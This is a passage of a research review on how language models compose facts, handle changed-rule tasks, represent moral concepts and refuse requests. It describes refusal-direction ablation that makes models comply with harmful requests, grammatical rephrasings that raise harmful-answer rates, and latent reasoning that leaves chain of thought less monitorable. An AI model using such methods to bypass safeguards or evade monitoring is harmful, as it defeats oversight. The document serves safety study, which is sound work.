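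Two further results support this account. For single facts, a linear map could predict the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, as one would expect if the upper layers were only converting a finished answer into a word. The map worked much less well for two-step questions. The researchers also gave the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This training substantially improved accuracy on the combinations that had failed, though it included no two-step questions.

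The looped model avoids the problem by running the same four layers twice. The layers that look up Texas from Dallas can look up Austin from Texas on the second pass. Sharing the layers pushes the model during training to represent an entity it has worked out in the same form as one it has read. The similarity between the two forms, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. With facts taken from a real database and written in ordinary language, looped models still scored 62 to 79 percent on combinations whose second fact was isolated.

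Facts from pretraining probably combine more easily because many of them appear in combination in ordinary text. This would explain what Balesni and colleagues found when the second step used a real fact. It also resembles one explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model represents a person differently as a cue and as an answer. In both cases, the model learns a fact in one part of the network and has to use it in another.

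### What writing down a step changes

In the experiments so far, the facts were stored in the models' weights. Models in the reversal experiments did much better when the facts were in the prompt, but two-step questions can be hard even then. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, gave models the birth years of three people and linked three more people to them by a shared year. For example, a prompt might state that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The models then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". The information took up about 100 tokens, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

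The study covered transformers and several alternative designs, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens of text. Almost all scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. On a similar task in which the prompt stated the person's own birth year, every model scored at least 99 percent when there was no unrelated text.

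These models had no training after pretraining, and larger ones may well do better. Still, the failure is striking, because the problem can be split into two questions of a kind the models answer easily, "Who was born in the same year as Bob?" and then "When was Ann born?" Writing out intermediate steps, often called chain of thought, splits the problem in the same way, because once a model has written "Ann", the name is part of its input.

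Writing out intermediate steps helps because, within one token, information moves only upward through a transformer's layers, so each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one it depends on. A written word goes back in at the first layer. If a model writes "Texas", it can then find the capital using the layers that learned the fact, and the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't arise. Allen-Zhu points out that latent and written reasoning can work together. A model that can take two reasoning steps within each written step could, in principle, reason twice as far in the same number of written steps.

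A model that can answer a two-step question only by writing out the steps has the necessary facts and concepts. Without the written steps, it fails to pass the intermediate result to the layers that could use it. If it also fails with written steps, a missing fact or concept becomes more likely, but the model can also fail to use an intermediate result it has written down. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a compositionality gap of 18 percent in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49 percent in GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning. For DeepSeek's models, the gap fell only from 41 to 31 percent.

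Long chains of written steps are particularly prone to error. If each step independently had a 98 percent chance of being right, a chain of 50 steps would be entirely correct only 36 percent of the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that errors are not spread evenly across steps. In a puzzle with 50 actions by different people, 79 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

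At these points, the model had signals for both the right and the wrong continuation, and certain attention heads strengthened the wrong one. Switching off a single head often restored the right answer, so here too the model had the information it needed and did not use it. When the researchers told their system exactly where the errors were, Qwen's average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 41.7 to 61.3 percent. A version that had to detect likely errors itself gained 6.8 points.

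The same distinction applies to rules of conduct, though none of these experiments tested them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model never to change "protected records", and explains that medical files are protected. A later task involves a file of blood test results. The model has to recognize the results as a medical file and then recall the rule that protects such files. If its training included the rule only as an isolated statement, those are the conditions under which Zhang and colleagues' model failed. The model might change the file even though it could explain the rule and classify the file correctly if asked. Prompting it to write down what kind of file it has might prevent the mistake.

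### Latent reasoning in frontier models

Larger models are much better at latent reasoning than the controlled experiments might suggest. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from around the start of 2026, Greenblatt tested commercial models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The two facts are so unrelated that a text is unlikely to combine them. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. Greenblatt excluded phrases like "the 17th US president" because a model may treat them as another name for Andrew Johnson.

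| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four steps. Gemini's scores are less certain than the other models' because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning and had to mark any answer that showed reasoning as wrong. If some reasoning stayed hidden, Gemini's scores are too high.

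The results for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this list, Gemini's scores were 46 and 18 percent. The added numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more tokens to compute over. Unlike written steps, they don't feed an intermediate answer back into the first layer, so it is surprising that they help so much.

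Another comparison shows how much harder it is to use one result to find the next. Asked to add two numbers, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died, Gemini was right 89 percent of the time, since it can look up both numbers at once. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum, accuracy fell to 36 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5 it fell from 86 to 7 percent. But when the prompt contained tables with all the facts needed, and the question and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. That version only requires matching text in tables, but it confirms that a large model can follow a chain of steps that Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models could not.

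By late 2026 the strongest models could solve harder problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the tests. The figures come from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

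Better text prediction seems to be part of the reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their pretrained versions have lower perplexity, which means they predict text more accurately. Some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, it may benefit from the same reuse of layers that let Zhang and colleagues' small model apply isolated facts in the second step.

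Astra's result makes it unlikely that the failures of small models reflect a fixed limit of language models. It doesn't show how well Astra combines separately learned facts from its weights, because a maths problem tests a long internal computation on information in the prompt. A model that can take more steps internally also has less need to write them down, so its written reasoning is a less complete record of how it reaches its answers.

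## Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another way to tell a general procedure from a memorised answer is to keep a familiar task and change one of its conventions. The steps stay the same but lead to a different answer, so a model that repeats the usual answer will be wrong. Researchers call these altered tasks counterfactual tasks.

Take addition in base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8. A column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, and otherwise the method is the one children learn at school. The sum 27 + 62 then comes out differently:

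| Step | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right column, 7 + 2 | Nine: write 9 | Nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Left column, 2 + 6 | Eight: write 8 | Eight plus the carried 1 is nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

To add in a different base, a model that has learned to add columns and carry only has to change the number at which it carries, while a model that has only learned what usually follows "27 + 62 =" will still write 89, the base-10 answer. Some sums don't distinguish these models. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases.

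### Eleven tasks from 2023

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this design to eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and music. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and Google's PaLM-2. Most of the changes were modest. For programming, they invented a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. For chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops.

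A model might fail such a task only because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base nine (the answer is 20). The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Easier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
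| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Placing objects on a map | Compass turned halfway round | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Finding a note in a melody | Another key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

GPT-4 usually understood the changed rule but still did worse under it. The other models also tended to do worse, with some exceptions. For example, PaLM-2 placed objects more accurately with north and south swapped (95 percent) than with an ordinary compass (84 percent). Wu and colleagues suggest that the swapped version may have been familiar from some plotting software, where the vertical axis points down.

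These scores come from early-2023 models and don't describe current ones. The objections to the test still matter because they apply to any version of it.

### Difficulty, rarity and habit

A changed task may be harder than the original. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than sums in base ten, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first find it in the usual key and then convert it. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored 60 percent in base eight and 74 percent in base sixteen, but only 39 percent in base nine and 57 percent in base eleven. Base sixteen needs six digits beyond 0 to 9, so it is hardly easier than base eleven. Bases eight and sixteen are common in computing, so GPT-4 had probably seen much more of them.

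That makes rarity the better explanation, but a model that struggles with a rare rule hasn't necessarily memorised the answers under the usual one. GPT-4 added pairs of four-digit numbers correctly 83 percent of the time in base ten, but only 15 percent of the time in base nine. It is unlikely to have memorised the base-ten sums, because there are 81 million possible pairs. Its wrong answers in base nine may therefore have come from a general procedure for base ten. Such a procedure is more abstract than a memorised sum, because it works for numbers the model has never seen together, but less abstract than a concept of addition that holds in any base.

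GPT-4's first scores, from prompts that gave only the instruction, also understated its ability. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on two-digit sums in base nine rose from 39 to 88 percent, compared with almost 100 percent in base ten.

Wu and colleagues accept that people under time pressure might also do worse when the rules change, but expect them to succeed if they have time to think and correct themselves. They don't treat reasoning and reciting as mutually exclusive, partly because GPT-4 tended to do better under the changed rule on the same items where it did better under the usual one.

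A partial drop could come from a general procedure competing with a strong habit. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found something like this inside Gemma-2 9B. They gave the model sums that were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new problem such as "3+3=", where the intended answer is 7. After 16 examples, the model answered as intended 86 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced the output of six attention heads with the output those heads produce when the examples are ordinary sums, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

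The same heads helped the model shift a multiple-choice answer from A to B and shift letters in a simple cipher. Gemma therefore seems to have a fairly abstract procedure for moving one step along a sequence, which it can apply after quite different computations.

The model was much worse at recognising when an adjustment was needed. Ye and colleagues gave it 32 examples of addition in base eight and sorted the test questions by how the base-ten answer had to change.

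| Example | Base ten | Base eight | Change needed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None | 93% |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Both digits | 16% |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Last digit | 14% |

In most of the errors in the last two rows, Gemma gave the base-ten sum unchanged. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma first adds in base ten and then sometimes corrects the result in its later layers. A general method for adding in base eight would not need the base-ten sum. Gemma is small and had to answer without writing out steps, so larger models may work differently. Still, its correct answers came mostly from sums where the base-ten answer is also right in base eight, which overall accuracy would not have shown.

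The same mixture could occur with theft. Suppose a prompt includes the rule that anyone may take coats from the red rail for free. A model could state this rule correctly and still condemn someone who takes one, because in most text, taking someone else's coat is theft. Refusals that depend on the wording of a request may have a similar cause.

Newer models still have some of this problem. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base ten and base seven, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-ten addition at least once. In base-seven multiplication, the worst of the four combinations, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 percent of the problems.

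The smallest model got 8 percent of three-digit base-seven additions right on its first attempt, but solved 98 percent within 32 attempts. It could carry out the procedure, but unreliably. Liu and colleagues were studying repeated attempts, not memorisation. Multiplying long numbers is also hard in any base. They didn't test the leading companies' strongest models, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap has closed in those.

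### Shuffled alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver is told that "a b c" becomes "a b d" and has to work out what "i j k" becomes. The answer is "i j l", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute over such puzzles that began in 2023. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, and argued that it had acquired a human-like ability to reason by analogy.

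Lewis and Mitchell then changed the alphabet. Suppose the prompt gives the alphabet as "d q m x b t k r". If "d q m" becomes "d q x", then "b t k" should become "b t r", because r follows k in this order. Using the ordinary alphabet would give "b t l". GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with altered alphabets. People did about equally well with both, so the objection that people do worse too doesn't hold, at least on this task.

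Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models might have trouble with counting, not analogy. When GPT-4 could run code to count positions in the shuffled alphabet, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did, but it did significantly worse without code. Lewis and Mitchell disagreed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They argued that finding the letter after k doesn't require knowing that k is seventh in the new order, and that the puzzles are meant to test general analogical reasoning, not arithmetic with letter positions.

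Lewis and Mitchell are right that the puzzle can be solved without counting. But a model that can write code to solve it must have identified the relation between the first two strings, so GPT-4's success with code is evidence that it had the concept of a next letter in an arbitrary order. It often failed to apply that concept unaided. Both sides' results fit this reading, which again distinguishes having a concept from using it. The dispute concerns GPT-4 and its predecessors, whose scores don't establish limits on later models.

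### Memorised phrases in written reasoning

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made a milder change. It kept the rules of arithmetic but varied the names and numbers in school word problems, so that a model could not simply repeat a published answer. It reported that accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so this result may not hold for newer models either.

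A lower score doesn't show where in its reasoning a model went wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to find out with OLMo 2, an open model whose training text is available to search. For each token in a written solution, they took the model's 20 likeliest candidates and counted how often each one follows the immediately preceding words in the training text. They then calculated

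local score = rank correlation between a candidate's probability and its frequency after those words

A score of 1 would mean that the model ranks the candidates exactly as an n-gram model would. Two related scores compare the candidates' probabilities with how often the candidates occur alongside influential words in the question or in the solution so far.

In one example, OLMo had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item, then incorrectly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the model may have followed it instead of its own count.

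Across four tasks, the local score was the highest of the three for 44 to 67 percent of wrong tokens. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest memorisation score of any kind was wrong 31 percent of the time, against 14 percent for a random token. The scores therefore correlate with errors, but this doesn't show that memorisation caused them. A common phrase may be likely for good reasons, and Li and colleagues didn't remove the phrase from the training data to see whether the error disappeared.

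Memorisation also helped in ordinary problems, where correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones. In unusual versions, with larger numbers, decimals or binary notation, the incorrect steps had higher scores. These changes reduced OLMo's accuracy on school word problems from 82 to 26 percent, though binary decimals are harder as well as rarer.

In the most informative case, a task that involved capitalising book titles, OLMo was right on familiar titles 88 percent of the time when it answered directly but only 27 percent when it wrote out the steps. It could recall how the titles look in print better than it could carry out the procedure. Writing out steps therefore doesn't always mean that a model is reasoning instead of reciting.

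### Memorised exceptions

Memorised answers and general computation can also coexist in the same calculation. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 percent of which had random wrong answers. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. The model can reproduce such an answer only by memorising it.

After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of the corrupted problems, even though it had seen only wrong answers to them in training. It had learned the rule and applied it to the exceptions. Later it also memorised the wrong answers, but still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

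Du and colleagues then applied the trained model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate states on the corrupted problems, as Khandelwal and Pavlick had done with Llama. In the layer before the last, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the problems and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, it gave the memorised digit almost every time. The model appears to compute the correct sum first and replace it with the memorised one at the end.

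The researchers also trained a model on two-step questions, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. When they removed the information about the mentor from the model's internal state, the model became less likely to produce the memorised answers, even though looking up a memorised answer shouldn't require knowing who Adam's mentor is. The effect was weaker than on answers the model had to work out, but it suggests that the memorised answers relied partly on the general computation.

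These models had at most eight layers, and the rule they learned held for the great majority of examples. If many more examples had wrong answers, the rule would eventually break down. Within those limits, a memorised wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the general procedure. A model with a sound general rule against theft could also have memorised exceptions that would appear only in the situations where they apply.

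### A new mathematical result

All these tests start from problems whose answers people already know. Solving an open problem provides a different kind of evidence. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5.

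The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two inputs can give the same output. The counterexample takes three numbers and returns three:

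F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result independently in the proof assistant Isabelle.

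In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and here all of them are zero.

Mathematicians later worked out why this surprising result holds. The map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, though its formula hides this. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. This is why three different inputs can share one output.

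The conjecture was open, so Fable could not have recited a known answer. The strict recitation view, that models only reproduce what they have read, can't explain this result. A weaker version, that a model combines memorised techniques and checks many candidates, is still possible, but choosing promising candidates from so large a space would itself take considerable abstraction.

The formula doesn't show how Fable represents a polynomial map, or whether it used anything like the explanation in terms of factors. People also contributed to the result, and the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. A model that can help find such a map can presumably add in base nine, but a single success doesn't show how often it would slip back into base ten, which is the kind of failure rate the changed-rule tests measure.

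## Moral concepts and refusal inside the model

Changing the rules of a task can reveal through a model's behavior when it falls back on a habit. For moral judgments and refusals, researchers have also examined the model's internals. A model that refuses to help with a theft might do so because it represents the theft as harmful, or because the request resembles ones it learned to refuse.

### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

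Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and altering one of the model's components changes the answer from "wrong" to "justified". That component could be responding to the moral subject matter, the task of judging someone's conduct, or the word "morally", so this result alone doesn't show that it represents a moral concept.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used pairs of short phrases to separate the three readings. The phrases in each pair differ by one to three tokens, which make one phrase better than the other by some standard.

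| Standard | Shared part of the phrase | Better version begins | Worse version begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | "… a crying child at the playground" | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | "… the tent before the first camping trip" | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | "… the host when you arrive at a party" | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Evidence | "… a surprising statistic before citing it" | Verifying | Trusting |

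Other pairs concerned taste. The last group was purely descriptive and didn't involve anyone's conduct. For example, one pair contrasted a harvest after steady rain with one after a drought. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which standard each was written for. The researchers kept 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive.

They gave each phrase to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. A component that responds to moral content should matter more for the moral pairs with either ending. One that responds to norms in general should matter as much for the tent and the party host as for the crying child. One that responds to the word "morally" should matter only when that word is present.

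A model's verdict was the total probability it gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. To measure an attention head, the researchers ran the worse version of a pair with that head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They then calculated

share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

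Without this correction, most attention heads can appear specific to moral content. When the researchers compared moral sentences with neutral ones by the raw size of the effects, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had a significantly larger effect on the moral sentences.

The main test used the ten heads in each model that an earlier search on other moral sentences had singled out. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms, and without the word it was 0.90 times. Neither the moral reading nor the cue-word reading predicts this, since the heads were no more important for moral pairs than for the others and still mattered without the word.

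The models' moral judgments do depend on these heads. When the prompt contained "morally", removing the heads' output reduced the preference for the better version by 23 percent on moral pairs and 28 percent on pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments, it reduced the difference between the models' judgments of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

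The heads' role may extend beyond judging conduct. The researchers added descriptive pairs about people, such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens but nobody does anything right or wrong. Without the cue word, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. They seem to belong to a general circuit for good and bad that the models also use for morality.

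### What happens to "moral features"

Liga and colleagues also examined sparse autoencoder features that an earlier search had selected for distinguishing moral sentences from neutral ones. The cue word mattered most for these features. In one autoencoder, they swapped the last words of the moral and neutral phrases and measured the average strength of the selected features.

| Content of the phrase | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
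|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

A phrase about the weather followed by "morally" activated these features far more strongly than a moral phrase without the word. The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders. When both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", the descriptive ones activated the features 70 to 99 percent as strongly as the moral ones.

These results cast doubt on earlier reports of moral neurons and features. Most of the studies that Liga and colleagues reviewed called a component moral because it responded differently to moral and neutral text, or because changing it altered a moral answer. Their own search used the same criteria and mostly found general evaluation circuits and word detectors. The earlier components may still be moral, since they came from other models and texts, but confirming this would require testing them against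 etiquette or prudence and with the moral vocabulary removed. The search may also have missed better moral features, because its autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

The models can identify which standard applies. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Each of the 14 models gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among the five standards.

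The model's internal states encode more than the topic of a phrase. Some additional pairs differed only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. A classifier trained on the internal states for the main pairs picked out the moral phrase in 90 percent of these additional pairs.

But the information has only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models where the researchers could test this, removing or swapping the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent, and weakened it less or not at all on other pairs.

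So a model of this kind probably uses largely the same attention heads to judge a theft "wrong" as to judge ignoring a host "rude", and separately represents that theft is a moral matter. A concept of badness that covers thefts, bad manners and forgotten tents is more abstract than a concept of moral wrongness, so it is not a surface pattern. But developers want a model to give moral reasons more weight than manners or convenience, and a shared circuit does not guarantee that. The models' answers are mildly encouraging. In 11 of 28 comparisons they judged a harm to others more severely than the same harm to oneself, and they never judged it less severely.

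These results all come from fairly small models completing sentences. When the models instead had to choose between the two versions, shown as options A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. The study did not test conversation or action.

### Several moral dimensions with something in common

If models have moral concepts, they might have a single general one or several separate ones. In moral foundations theory, from psychology, human moral judgment draws on distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In a rival theory, these concerns all reduce to perceived harm.

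Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They calculated a direction for each one by subtracting averages:

v(care) = mean state for scenarios about care − mean state for contrasting scenarios

The contrasting scenarios came from the other foundations or from breaches of social convention. Of the studies Liga and colleagues review, only this one compares moral content with another kind of norm.

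The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, each direction separated posts about its foundation from other posts. The reported scores were above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the weakest directions may be only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning strengthened some directions, such as care in Llama-3.1-8B, and weakened others, including all five in Qwen2.5-7B. Models evidently learn the moral distinctions in pretraining, and later training adjusts them.

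Adding a direction to a model's internal state shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. This shows that the directions can influence what a model writes about its values, but not how much the model relies on them without this intervention. Removing directions had small effects in Liga and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for caution.

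*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how the foundations relate to one another. It trained a separate probe for each of six foundations (the five above and liberty) on small OLMo models that had not been fine-tuned. It paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The similarity between two probe directions is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

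The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, measured the same way. The moral foundations therefore share a component but are far from a single direction. This component appeared within the first 5,000 training steps.

Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks a rule to relieve a patient's pain. On average, the directions for the two relevant foundations accounted for only about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. The rest might represent the conflict itself or other properties of the dilemma texts.

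It isn't clear that the shared component is moral. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control for this is still missing. Sentiment was the only evaluative concept in the non-moral set, so no two concepts in that set could have shared a component for good and bad. Liga and colleagues found that the directions from acceptable to unacceptable conduct were nearly the same for moral pairs as for other norms, with similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. They measured a different contrast, but their result makes it likely that the moral foundations share a general distinction between good and bad, as at least part of what they have in common.

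### The refusal direction

A model can represent an act as wrong and still help with it. Research on whether behaviour uses the concept has concentrated on refusals, which are easy to count. The central idea comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose method Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, describe. It calculates the refusal direction as

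r = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests

Removing this direction at every layer makes a model comply with most harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer makes the model refuse more often.

The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so r could represent harm, refusal or both. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that r is mostly a control for refusing. Besides harmful requests, models decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. The researchers calculated directions for 11 sets of such requests, some harmful and some not, in three open models. Many of the directions differed considerably, with similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

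Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind.

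Removing directions revealed differences between types of refusal that adding them had not. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the other categories. A single direction can therefore be used to control refusal effectively, but it does not fully describe refusal. Adding the direction also makes a model decline harmless requests, so the direction is not itself a concept of harm.

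### Recognising harm without refusing

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, the connection between them may depend on something irrelevant, such as grammar. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in *Mood Matters* (2026). They rewrote 100 harmful requests in several grammatical forms that kept the meaning, and gave them to 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a failure if a model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

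All 16 models failed more often when the grammar changed. The same grammatical form was the worst for every model, raising failure rates by 15 to 71 percentage points over the original form. In three of the eight model families, the larger version had the bigger increase, so larger models were not consistently safer.

By contrast, a probe of the models' internal states was about 70 percent accurate on every form, where chance was 50 percent. The researchers trained it on only the original form to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar, then tested it on the others. The probe was far from perfect and could have missed differences that a better one would detect. Still, if changing the grammar had kept the model from representing the harm, the probe's accuracy should have fallen. Klerings and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent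 harmfulness separately from the refusal direction.

Klerings and colleagues searched Gemma-2 2B for features that vary with grammatical form and influence the refusal direction, to find what else refusal depends on. They found one in an early layer. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously complied with in the other forms. Some effect was expected, because they had chosen a strength that pushed the refusal signal past its usual threshold, but amplifying random features at the same strength reversed only 18 percent of these answers.

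The same intervention made the model refuse only about half to two thirds of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Suppressing the feature in the original form produced harmful answers just 8 percent of the time. Klerings and colleagues compare the mechanism to a soft logical "and". The model is most likely to refuse when a request is harmful and also has the familiar form, but strong evidence of harm can partly make up for an unfamiliar form.

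They traced this dependence to fine-tuning data. In three open datasets, 59 to 87 percent of the requests had the same grammatical form, depending on the dataset and training stage. To test whether this imbalance causes the problem, they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of safety examples, one only in the usual form and one in varied forms.

| Form of the harmful requests | Safety examples in one form | Safety examples in many forms |
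|---|---|---|
| Usual form | 0% | 23% |
| Worst form after one-form training | 85% | 8% |

The figures are failure rates. Training on varied examples removed most of the weakness with little change in general ability, so the training data is at least part of the cause. The paper describes this as reducing the worst case from 85 to 8 percent, but after varied training the worst case was the usual form, at 23 percent, possibly because the new dataset contained fewer safety examples in that form, while most of the ordinary requests the model learned to follow were still in it.

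The developers' examples fit both the intended rule, "refuse harmful requests", and a narrower one, "refuse harmful requests phrased like these examples". The model clearly learned something other than the intended rule. It already represented harm in a way that held across grammatical forms, but training on the examples did little to make it rely on that representation alone.

### No wording that always works, and no wording that settles the matter

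A second August 2026 study, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues), found no comparable pattern in commercial models. It used 370 harmful requests in their original wording and in four altered versions, including rephrased and translated ones. Only six of the 20 comparisons between an altered version and the original showed a significant difference, and in most of those the altered version produced fewer unsafe answers. No single version was the most dangerous across models.

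For individual requests, though, the wording affected how models responded. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. It also gives, for a separate set of harmless requests, the percentage that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other version.

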